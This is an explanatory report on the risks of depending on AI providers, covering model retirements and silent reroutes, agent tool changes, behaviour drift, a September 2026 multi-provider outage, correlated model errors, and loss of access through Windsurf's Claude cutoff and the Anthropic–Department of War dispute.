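Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. From January 2026, Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and from May it pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer who uses such a name never has to deal with a shutdown, but the program's behaviour can change on a day that Google chooses. Google gives two weeks' notice by email, and in July it clarified that this applies to breaking changes, which make existing requests invalid. A switch that changes only the answers may therefore come without an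 email.

It can also be unclear whether a model's name refers to one fixed version. OpenAI's models often have a general name, such as "gpt-5-mini", and a dated one for an exact version. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the June notice covered both. OpenAI's August list gave only the dated names, while the November list included the general ones too.

An error is better for the shop, because a failed refund is easier to fix than a wrong one. A news-summary website might prefer any competent answer to an error. Providers could let each customer choose.

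### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews may get only about two weeks, and safety or legal problems can shorten any of these periods. On its June page, Google promised advance notice but no minimum period, and described its listed dates as the earliest possible. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version, and blocks new users from the old version a month before retiring it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

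| Model or agent | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | Old name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | returns an error |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | returns an error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | leads to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Antigravity, May version | 17 September 2026 | 5 October 2026 | 18 days | shut down |
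| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | leads to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | none | leads to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like generally available models, which should have had six months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the shorter period. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for only eight weeks when Google announced its replacement and, the same day, rerouted requests to the new model. Google may consider short notice acceptable because programs keep running when their requests are rerouted, but customers need time to test a new model even if the old name still works.

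### New tools, new settings

Antigravity, the agent in the table, can write and run code, manage files and browse the web. It does this with built-in tools, and Google changed several of them in the September version:

| Job | May version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | write_file, with "path" and "content" | write_to_file, with "TargetFile", "CodeContent" and two more fields |
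| Edit a file | write_file, with the complete new text | replace_file_content, with line numbers and the new lines |
| Read part of a file | read_file, starting from a given byte | view_file, from one line to another |
| List a folder | list_files, with "path" | list_dir, with "DirectoryPath" |

Customers who ran these tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt. A program that didn't recognise the new names would fail immediately, which is easy to notice. A hasty repair that translated only the names could do more damage, because the update would then cause the same kind of mismatch as the one between cents and dollars. If the new agent requested line 400 of a file, the old code would start at byte 400, perhaps ten lines in. If the agent corrected two lines, code that expects a complete text would replace the whole file with those two lines.

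Customers who ran Antigravity on Google's computers and read only its final text only had to change the version name. The tools were hidden from these customers' programs, as Parnas recommended, so Google could redesign the tools freely.

Interface changes can also affect rerouted requests. Some developers write the start of the model's reply themselves, for example an opening bracket, so that the model continues in a data format. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this, but Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove such openings because the newer model doesn't support them. A program that relies on one could therefore fail even though Google rerouted its requests to keep it running.

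The same setting can cause an error in one interface and be ignored without warning in another. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models, reports that this happens when a program asks Gemini 3.8 Flash for "minimal" reasoning. Google's own interface returns an error. Its alternative interface, which imitates OpenAI's, ignores the setting, and Google bills the customer for the reasoning as usual.

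OpenAI's replacement models also need care because they can accept different settings. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a level of reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna don't list it. Luna can use tools through the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces only if reasoning is set to "none", which GPT-6.2 Sol rejects. TecAdmin sensibly advises developers to keep the model's name in one setting, but changing that setting may not be enough. The replacement may also cost more. TecAdmin lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and its recommended successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5.

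### Measuring a change in behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a set of easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as Python code without editing fell from 52% to 10%. In the first release of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

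Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that neither figure showed a loss of ability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped Python from running it, and the study had not checked whether the code inside was correct. With the marks removed, GPT-4's June answers ran more often than its March ones. Every number in the prime number test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the score fell because GPT-4's usual answer had changed. A later version of the study added numbers that weren't prime.

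The critics were right about ability, but the 10% figure still matters for modular systems. A program that sent GPT-4's text straight to Python would have broken in June, however good the model's code was, because its developer had assumed the text would contain no formatting marks. OpenAI had never promised that.

More recent experiments suggest that switching to a different model preserves most behaviour but breaks a few requirements. At the rate of about 6% that Yang and colleagues measured for unstated requirements, a team with 30 of them should expect each update to break one or two, without knowing in advance which. The small model that Mu and colleagues tested was more fragile and failed when they reordered its input fields, but it had learned only one input format. A large general-purpose model would probably handle the change better.

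Many replacement models are better overall. In Yu and colleagues' business tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well with software tuned for a much weaker model. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash is not an upgrade*, a developer claims that the new model reasons worse and broke a product. Individual complaints like this are weak evidence about the average customer, but the product may well have broken, because a model can improve on most tasks and get worse at the one a particular customer needs.

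### Three faults at Anthropic

Pinning a model's version fixes its parameters, but not the computers and software that run them. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three separate faults in the company's systems had made some answers worse, although the models' names and parameters had stayed the same.

In the first fault, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Because the system tended to keep sending the same user to the same type of server, some developers could get repeated errors while others saw none.

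The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's AI chips. It occasionally made Claude produce a word that made no sense in context, such as a Thai or Chinese word in an English answer.

The third was a mismatch between number formats. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. Different parts of that software handled the probabilities at different levels of precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded. An earlier workaround had hidden a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates the software into instructions for the chips. The bug appeared when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

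Anthropic's own tests missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it never lowers quality because of high demand, and that it would run its quality tests continuously on the live systems.

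The provider wrote this account, but it is detailed and unflattering. Customers could not have prevented any of the faults by pinning a version, and they would have discovered them only by repeatedly testing the live service or through complaints from their own users.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

Suppose the shop's current model answers 95% of questions correctly, and the shop wants to know whether a replacement would answer only 92% correctly. The error rate would then rise from 5% to 8%, so customers would get 60% more wrong answers.

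With 200 test questions, the shop would expect 190 correct answers from the old model and 184 from the new one, a drop of 3 percentage points. But chance typically shifts the difference between two such results by about 2.5 points, so the shop would have only about a 23% chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of statistical significance.

If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number each one needs is

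*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With 95% and 92%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The shop needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones and looks only at those where the result changed. If 4% of the answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 questions are enough. If more answers change in both directions but the net drop stays the same, the number rises towards 1,055 again. Models can also answer the same question differently on different days, which adds changes that the update didn't cause.

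Average accuracy can hide a large drop on the questions that matter most. If refunds make up 5% of the questions and accuracy on them drops from 95% to 80%, that alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. The shop should therefore test refunds separately. Detecting a drop that large takes only about 75 refund questions per model.

Timing matters as much as size, because the shop has to run the old model, or at least save its answers, while that model still exists. Since 1 December, a customer of Google's developer service who tries to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.8 Flash gets answers from 3.8 Flash for both. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models before they switch. However, it scheduled Evals, its own tool for such tests, to close on 30 November, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown, and referred customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

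To catch faults like Anthropic's, the shop would have to repeat the test regularly, but a weekly test with the limits above would falsely show a drop in accuracy about once a year. It would also have missed the routing fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, only about eight of the 1,055 test questions would have been affected. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong, accuracy would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

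### Capacity, better successors and open weights

Google said it restricted the 2.5 models to keep enough capacity for existing customers and new applications. A provider has to keep each model loaded on expensive chips even when few people use it, so running fewer models lets the provider serve more customers. OpenAI says it retires models because newer ones are safer and more capable, some old ones have few users left, and a shorter list improves reliability and makes it easier to choose.

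These are good reasons to retire models eventually, but they don't settle how soon. Several people in c-endo's thread wanted to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one said that many would pay a premium for it. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some developers who want to use a model after its shutdown, so retirement is partly a question of price. A successor also doesn't always have the capacity that justified the change. After Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro in March 2026, a paying customer complained in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* of getting only "unavailable" errors for days.

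TecAdmin points out that a company can avoid forced changes by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, since nobody can retire its copy. The company can test a successor against the old model for as long as it likes. It also keeps its fine-tuned versions, and no provider can refuse it service.

But the company must then run the model itself, which Anthropic's engineers got wrong three times in one month. An update to the software that runs the model can make its answers worse even when the parameters stay the same, and that software has its own dependencies, such as vLLM. Small companies may instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting provider. The host can still withdraw it, but the customer can take the same parameters to another host and rerun its tests there. The shop's questions about orders and refunds change little from year to year, so a model that stays the same may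 suit it better than one that keeps improving.

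## The simultaneous outage of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

Providers usually tell customers in advance when they will retire a model, but outages come without warning. Customers usually protect against them with a fallback, often a second provider's model. On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, the large providers behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages at any one of them are common, but all three seldom go down together.

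### What failed, and when

According to WIRED, Anthropic was the first to report trouble, posting errors for Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on its status page at 6:23 a.m. Pacific Time (9:23 in New York). Grok, the model from SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, followed at 6:30. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, failed more than an hour later.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
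|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6:23 | 6:30 | 7:43 |
| End | 9:16 | 10:05 | 8:17 or 9:55 |
| Provider's explanation | "infrastructure issue" | outage at the Memphis computing centre | "routing error" |

OpenAI's outage has two possible end times. A spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error began at about 7:43 and that a solution was in place by about 8:17. But the company's incident record, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), apparently runs from 7:58 to 9:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors after the routing error. If that second period is the one in the incident record, the two overlap, because OpenAI opened the record while the routing error was still going on. Duke University's IT department did not mark the OpenAI problem as resolved until 11:33 Pacific Time, according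 to its log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026).

Models from the same company also recovered at different times. At 8:49, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that most Claude models were working again but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were not.

Products built on these models failed with them. Anthropic's outage affected Claude Code and the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Grok's API failed in two American regions. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Offering several providers' models evidently did not prevent these problems, since a user whose chosen model is down still has to switch to one that works.

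OpenAI mentioned ChatGPT and Codex in its statement and incident record, but not its API. Software that uses the API, like the online shop's assistant, may therefore have been able to reach OpenAI's models all morning. Duke's staff mentioned other applications that rely on those models, but perhaps only as a precaution. Developers may have lost access to only two of the three providers.

Some reports also included Google's Gemini. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists Gemini among the failures and says the companies confirmed them. Google did not confirm a Gemini outage. Users did complain about Gemini that morning, and International Business Times found that Google had reported a narrower fault with newly created access keys.

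### Memphis, a rush of users, the network or chance

SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to "our impacted compute partners". It didn't name the partners or explain what had gone wrong at the centre. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised "corrective action".

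Anthropic is one of those partners, though it may not have been one of the impacted ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a SpaceX share prospectus in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two SpaceX sites, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX's outage and Anthropic's errors were reported seven minutes apart, which suggests one cause. Anthropic reported first, but this does not count against a shared cause, because a status page shows when staff noticed a problem, not when it began.

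Could the timing be chance? Claude has many outages. The network-testing company Ookla counted 39 days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), or about three days in seven. If Claude has one outage on each such day, starting at a random minute, the chance that it starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is

(39 / 90) × (14 / 1,440) ≈ 0.4%

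If all of Claude's outages started within the same eight busy hours as Grok's, the chance of a coincidental near match would be about 1.3%. Grok fails on other days too, though, so one such match over a year or two would not be surprising. The rental agreement and the apology are better evidence of a link than the timing. The failure in Memphis probably caused at least part of Claude's outage, but Anthropic has called the outage only an "infrastructure issue" and declined to comment to WIRED. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and others, which may be why most Claude models recovered while Grok was still down.

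ChatGPT's outage needs another explanation. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes a theory from X users that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this theory. Engadget also found that complaints about ChatGPT began at around 7:30, shortly before OpenAI says the routing error occurred. Large ChatGPT outages are rare (Ookla counted two days with major outages that quarter), so one on the same morning as the Claude and Grok outages looks suspicious.

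OpenAI's own explanation, a routing error, counts against this. Such an error sends requests to the wrong place, and OpenAI has had them without any rush of users. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a faulty network rule that sent a large share of requests to the wrong internal service for 13 minutes. In another outage, according to OpenAI, people could not log in because a configuration update made the routing incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. That was a mismatch between two of OpenAI's own modules. Extra traffic might have exposed a similar weakness on 3 September, or led engineers to change the routing in a hurry, but OpenAI's statement mentions neither.

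The weakest explanation is a fault at a network or cloud company that all three used. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open the possibility of a shared dependency that public status pages don't cover. That explanation would also have to account for why ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok.

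Only the location of the cause is established for Grok's outage, and only the type of cause for OpenAI's. The problem in Memphis is likely to have affected Claude too, but this is unconfirmed, and any link from either to ChatGPT's outage is a guess. International Business Times noted a day later that none of the three companies had published a detailed account. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge how likely a repeat is while the causes remain unclear.

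Similar outages in June 2024 were no easier to explain. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed one morning from 7:33 to 10:17 Pacific Time, and that Claude and the search assistant Perplexity had shorter outages that morning. Tech Newsday suspected a larger common problem but could not identify one.

### Two providers with one weakness

Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of the time, about 53 minutes a year.

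Now suppose that a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a data centre that both rent. Every hour of that shared downtime hits both of them. With *p* for each provider's downtime and *β* for the shared part of it, the time when both are down is approximately

*P*(both down) ≈ *βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%

The first term is the common-cause failure and the second is bad luck. Here the first is twelve times as large as the second.

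| Share of downtime in common | Both down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |

Even if only 1% of each provider's downtime is shared, the joint downtime doubles compared with independent providers. Adding a third provider with the same weakness barely helps. If the shared tenth of downtime hits all three, they are all down together for 8.8 hours a year instead of 9.5, compared with about half a minute for three independent providers. The shop would gain much more by replacing its second provider with one that has nothing in common with the first, which would bring the joint downtime back to 53 minutes a year.

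It is difficult to find out what infrastructure two providers share. BTW Media points out that an OpenAI service may depend on infrastructure run by another company, so OpenAI may be responsible for a service it does not fully control. Few people would have guessed that Claude and Grok, which compete with each other, might depend on the same site in Memphis. The connection is growing. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, its payments to SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. By comparison, its agreement with Amazon commits it to at least $110 billion over ten years, or an average of a little over $0.9 billion a month.

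*β* is hard to estimate from experience. If a provider's 88 hours of downtime consist of ten outages, and each has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the shared cause, the chance of a year without any joint outage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A shop could easily have such a year and conclude that its two providers fail independently.

### When everyone has the same fallback

Two providers that share no equipment can also fail together if one goes down and its customers move to the other and overload it. This is the theory about ChatGPT's part in the 3 September outage, and the danger exists whether or not it happened that day.

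If one of three equally sized providers fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those receives 150% of its normal traffic. If they can handle only 125%, both will slow down or start refusing requests. With five providers, the remaining four would each receive 125% and could just cope. Real providers differ greatly in size, so a small one is in more danger. A tenth of the traffic from a failed competitor with 60 million requests an hour would overload a provider that normally handles 20 million and can manage 25 million.

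Retries make this worse. Programs often resend a request after an error, and if they resend every refused request three times, the provider has to turn away four requests for each customer it can't serve. Longer pauses between attempts and circuit breakers, which Paul and Nandy tested, reduce this extra load.

Customers switching from one provider to another can cause as much joint downtime as a shared data centre. If provider A is down 1% of the time, and one in ten of its outages overloads provider B and keeps it down until A is back, both are down for about 0.1% of the time from this cause alone. A list of B's suppliers would not reveal this risk. Switching to B is a sensible plan for a single company, which adds almost nothing to B's traffic, and it fails only when many thousands of companies have the same plan. A company can protect itself by paying for reserved capacity at its second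 provider, if the provider sells it, or by choosing a provider that few others use as their fallback.

### What complaints can measure

Ookla based the outage statistics on about 3.7 million reports that American users sent to the website Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The reports covered four AI services and two cloud companies. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when a service received more than ten times its normal number of reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading AI services combined had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

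| Service | Major disruption days, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

The increase is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that these services became eight or nine times less reliable. Many more people used them in 2026, and more users send more complaints about the same fault. If Ookla defined "normal" as an average over the whole period, a fast-growing service would have passed the limit more easily as it grew. A service that already draws many complaints every day also needs a far bigger outage to reach ten times that number. ChatGPT's two days and Claude's 39 therefore don't show that Claude was down twenty times as much, though Claude very likely had more outages.

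Complaints also cannot show how long a service was down, what share of requests failed, or who was at fault. People may complain because their home connection is broken or because they have read that everything is down. The complaints about Gemini on 3 September may include both kinds.

Providers' own records, by contrast, can understate an outage. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its largest number for the service in over a year, while Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's record rates the incident "minor". The record's list of affected components doesn't show how many users were affected, because a component is only a heading on a status page, as BTW Media explains about another OpenAI incident. Complaints are most useful for showing when trouble starts, sometimes before the provider admits to it. The shop has to count its own failed requests to learn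 how often a provider fails for the shop's purposes.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Software can easily detect an outage and switch to another provider, but a wrong answer doesn't trigger a switch. Some developers therefore send the same question to two models and act only if the answers agree, which works well if the models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more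 similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

An example shows how much this weakens the check. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 5% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions and agree on the same wrong answer on about 0.08%. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and that they then agree 60% of the time. The same wrong answer now passes the check on 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5% of questions, about 18 times as many. (The "half" is an assumption. The 60% describes only what happens once both models are wrong.)

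Part of the correlation between good models' errors may come from the tests. Public tests contain some questions with a wrong official answer, and two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. But some shared errors are certainly real, because models learn from much of the same public text, including its misconceptions. In a modular system, they can also receive the same bad input, such as an outdated refund policy.

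Using different models can still help, as it did in Chen and colleagues' debate system. But the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, so a developer should test them on the task at hand and count how often the second is right when the first is wrong.

### What a second provider is worth to the shop

Correlated errors matter much less when the second model is only a fallback, because it then has to be available and reasonably good but doesn't have to differ from the first. By the figures above, a second provider cuts the shop's downtime from 88 hours a year to 9.5, even if the two providers share a tenth of their downtime. On 3 September, a shop that used Claude first and OpenAI second would have had a working model for at least the first 80 minutes of Claude's outage, and perhaps for all of it if OpenAI's API stayed up. With Grok as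 its second provider, it would have had a working model for the first seven minutes.

The fallback gives worse answers if the shop wrote its prompts and tools for the other model, for the same reasons that a replacement model can break a working system. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 questions a day, and the fallback is right 92% of the time and the usual model 95%. About 3,650 questions a year arrive while the first provider is down. The fallback handles some 3,250 of these and gets about 260 wrong, roughly 100 more than the usual model would have. That is far better than no answers for questions about opening hours or delivery, but it may not be for refunds. The shop could therefore let the fallback answer questions and leave payments to a person until the first provider returns.

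Keeping the fallback ready also costs money all year. The shop has to test every prompt change on both models, and an unused fallback can stop working without anyone noticing if its provider retires the model or an access key expires. Sending it 2% of the live questions, or 20 a day, would reveal an expired key within hours. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 92% would take more than seven weeks, because the comparison needs 1,055 answers.

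The switching software can also fail, and every request passes through it. If a gateway such as LiteLLM is down 0.1% of the time, the shop's total downtime rises from about 0.11% to 0.21%, but the shop keeps most of the benefit of the second provider. A bad release such as LiteLLM 1.100.0 can do more harm, and a second provider doesn't help a customer whose gateway can't reach it.

Customers can also keep the model and change only the company that runs it, which takes less work because the prompts need little or no change. In *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, a forum thread about another outage, a commenter called Shakahs recommends renting Claude from Amazon or Google, which Shakahs has found more reliable than Anthropic's own service. Another commenter asks what happens to prompt caching. Text stored by one host is normally not available at another, so after a switch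 the first request in each conversation is charged at the full input price, at a time when many customers are switching at once.

This arrangement protects the shop from a fault in Anthropic's own servers, but not from a flaw in the model itself. It quite possibly would have protected the shop on 3 September, when Amazon and Google reported no cloud outage. For simple jobs, the shop could instead fall back to an ordinary web page that looks up orders by number and queues refund requests for staff. The page answers fewer questions than any model, but it keeps working when every AI provider is down.

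## When a provider or a government withdraws access

A provider can stop serving one customer while its model runs normally for everyone else, and a government can forbid people to use a working model. Customers can't foresee either from a status page or a retirement schedule, and unlike an outage, the loss of access may be permanent.

### How Windsurf lost most of its Claude supply

Windsurf is a coding tool whose users choose between models from several providers. In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold to Windsurf. In TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice". Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, puts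 the notice at less than a week. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice applied when it retired a model, and it was not retiring these.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported acquisition was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm other companies too.

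Later events fit Kaplan's main reason. OpenAI never completed the purchase, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was adding capacity that summer, so the shortage may have eased as well.

Windsurf kept working throughout. It bought access to Claude from other companies that host the model, but they couldn't supply enough at short notice. It therefore removed the Claude 3 models from free accounts and trials, unless users supplied their own Anthropic access key. It also cut the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users. Windsurf's modular design helped a lot, because Gemini was already connected and tested. A tool built around Claude alone, with no second host, could have been offline within a week.

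A customer can often see this kind of withdrawal coming. Once the takeover reports appeared, Anthropic had an obvious motive to stop supplying Windsurf. Windsurf could then have reserved capacity with another host, although it would have had to pay for capacity it might never need.

### Two limits on military use

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

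In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

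Unlike the unit of the "amount" field in the refund example, the limits here were written down. Both sides understood them but disagreed about who should set them.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had been designated one before.

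### What users had to remove

| Who | What they had to stop using | Deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | all Anthropic products | at once | main procurement agency restored access on 3 April |
| Department of War | all Anthropic products on its systems | 180 days | order still in force |
| Military contractors (formal order) | Anthropic products in work for the department | set through their contracts | order still in force |
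| Military contractors (Hegseth's post) | any business with Anthropic | at once | government conceded that no law allowed this |

The California court dates the 180-day order to 5 March. The appeals court in Washington dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On either date, the deadline fell at the start of September. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a ruling on 25 September let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal was unfinished three weeks after the deadline.

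Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This inventory would have been more useful before the order to stop. A California judge suspended the ban on 26 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, restored Claude a week later. Its users had been without Claude for five weeks.

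Replacing Claude on military systems was more work than changing a model's name in a setting. Before the department approves any new Claude model, its staff and the cloud companies that host the model test its security and run it on prompts that imitate real work. A replacement presumably needs similar tests. Contractors had to rebuild products they sold to the government, and one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations complained that nobody had explained what to do about work Claude had helped produce. Unlike a software package, which a company can delete, code written with Claude stays in the product after the company closes its account.

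Contractors also have to find out whether software from their suppliers uses Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a government contract, or Claude inside another company's software. The rule bars use "as part of the performance of the contract", which doesn't settle either case. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic's products altogether, although MeriTalk reports that they are still allowed to use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government has also asked contractors to certify that they don't use Claude, which is hard to do honestly without knowing which models every software supplier uses.

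### Different rulings under two laws

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also noted that a senior official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, though it fits a dispute over terms.

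The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it had refused to suspend the ban, saying that judges should not manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. The law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

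The courts also disagreed about whether the department had retaliated against Anthropic. The appeals court concluded that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. The court also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

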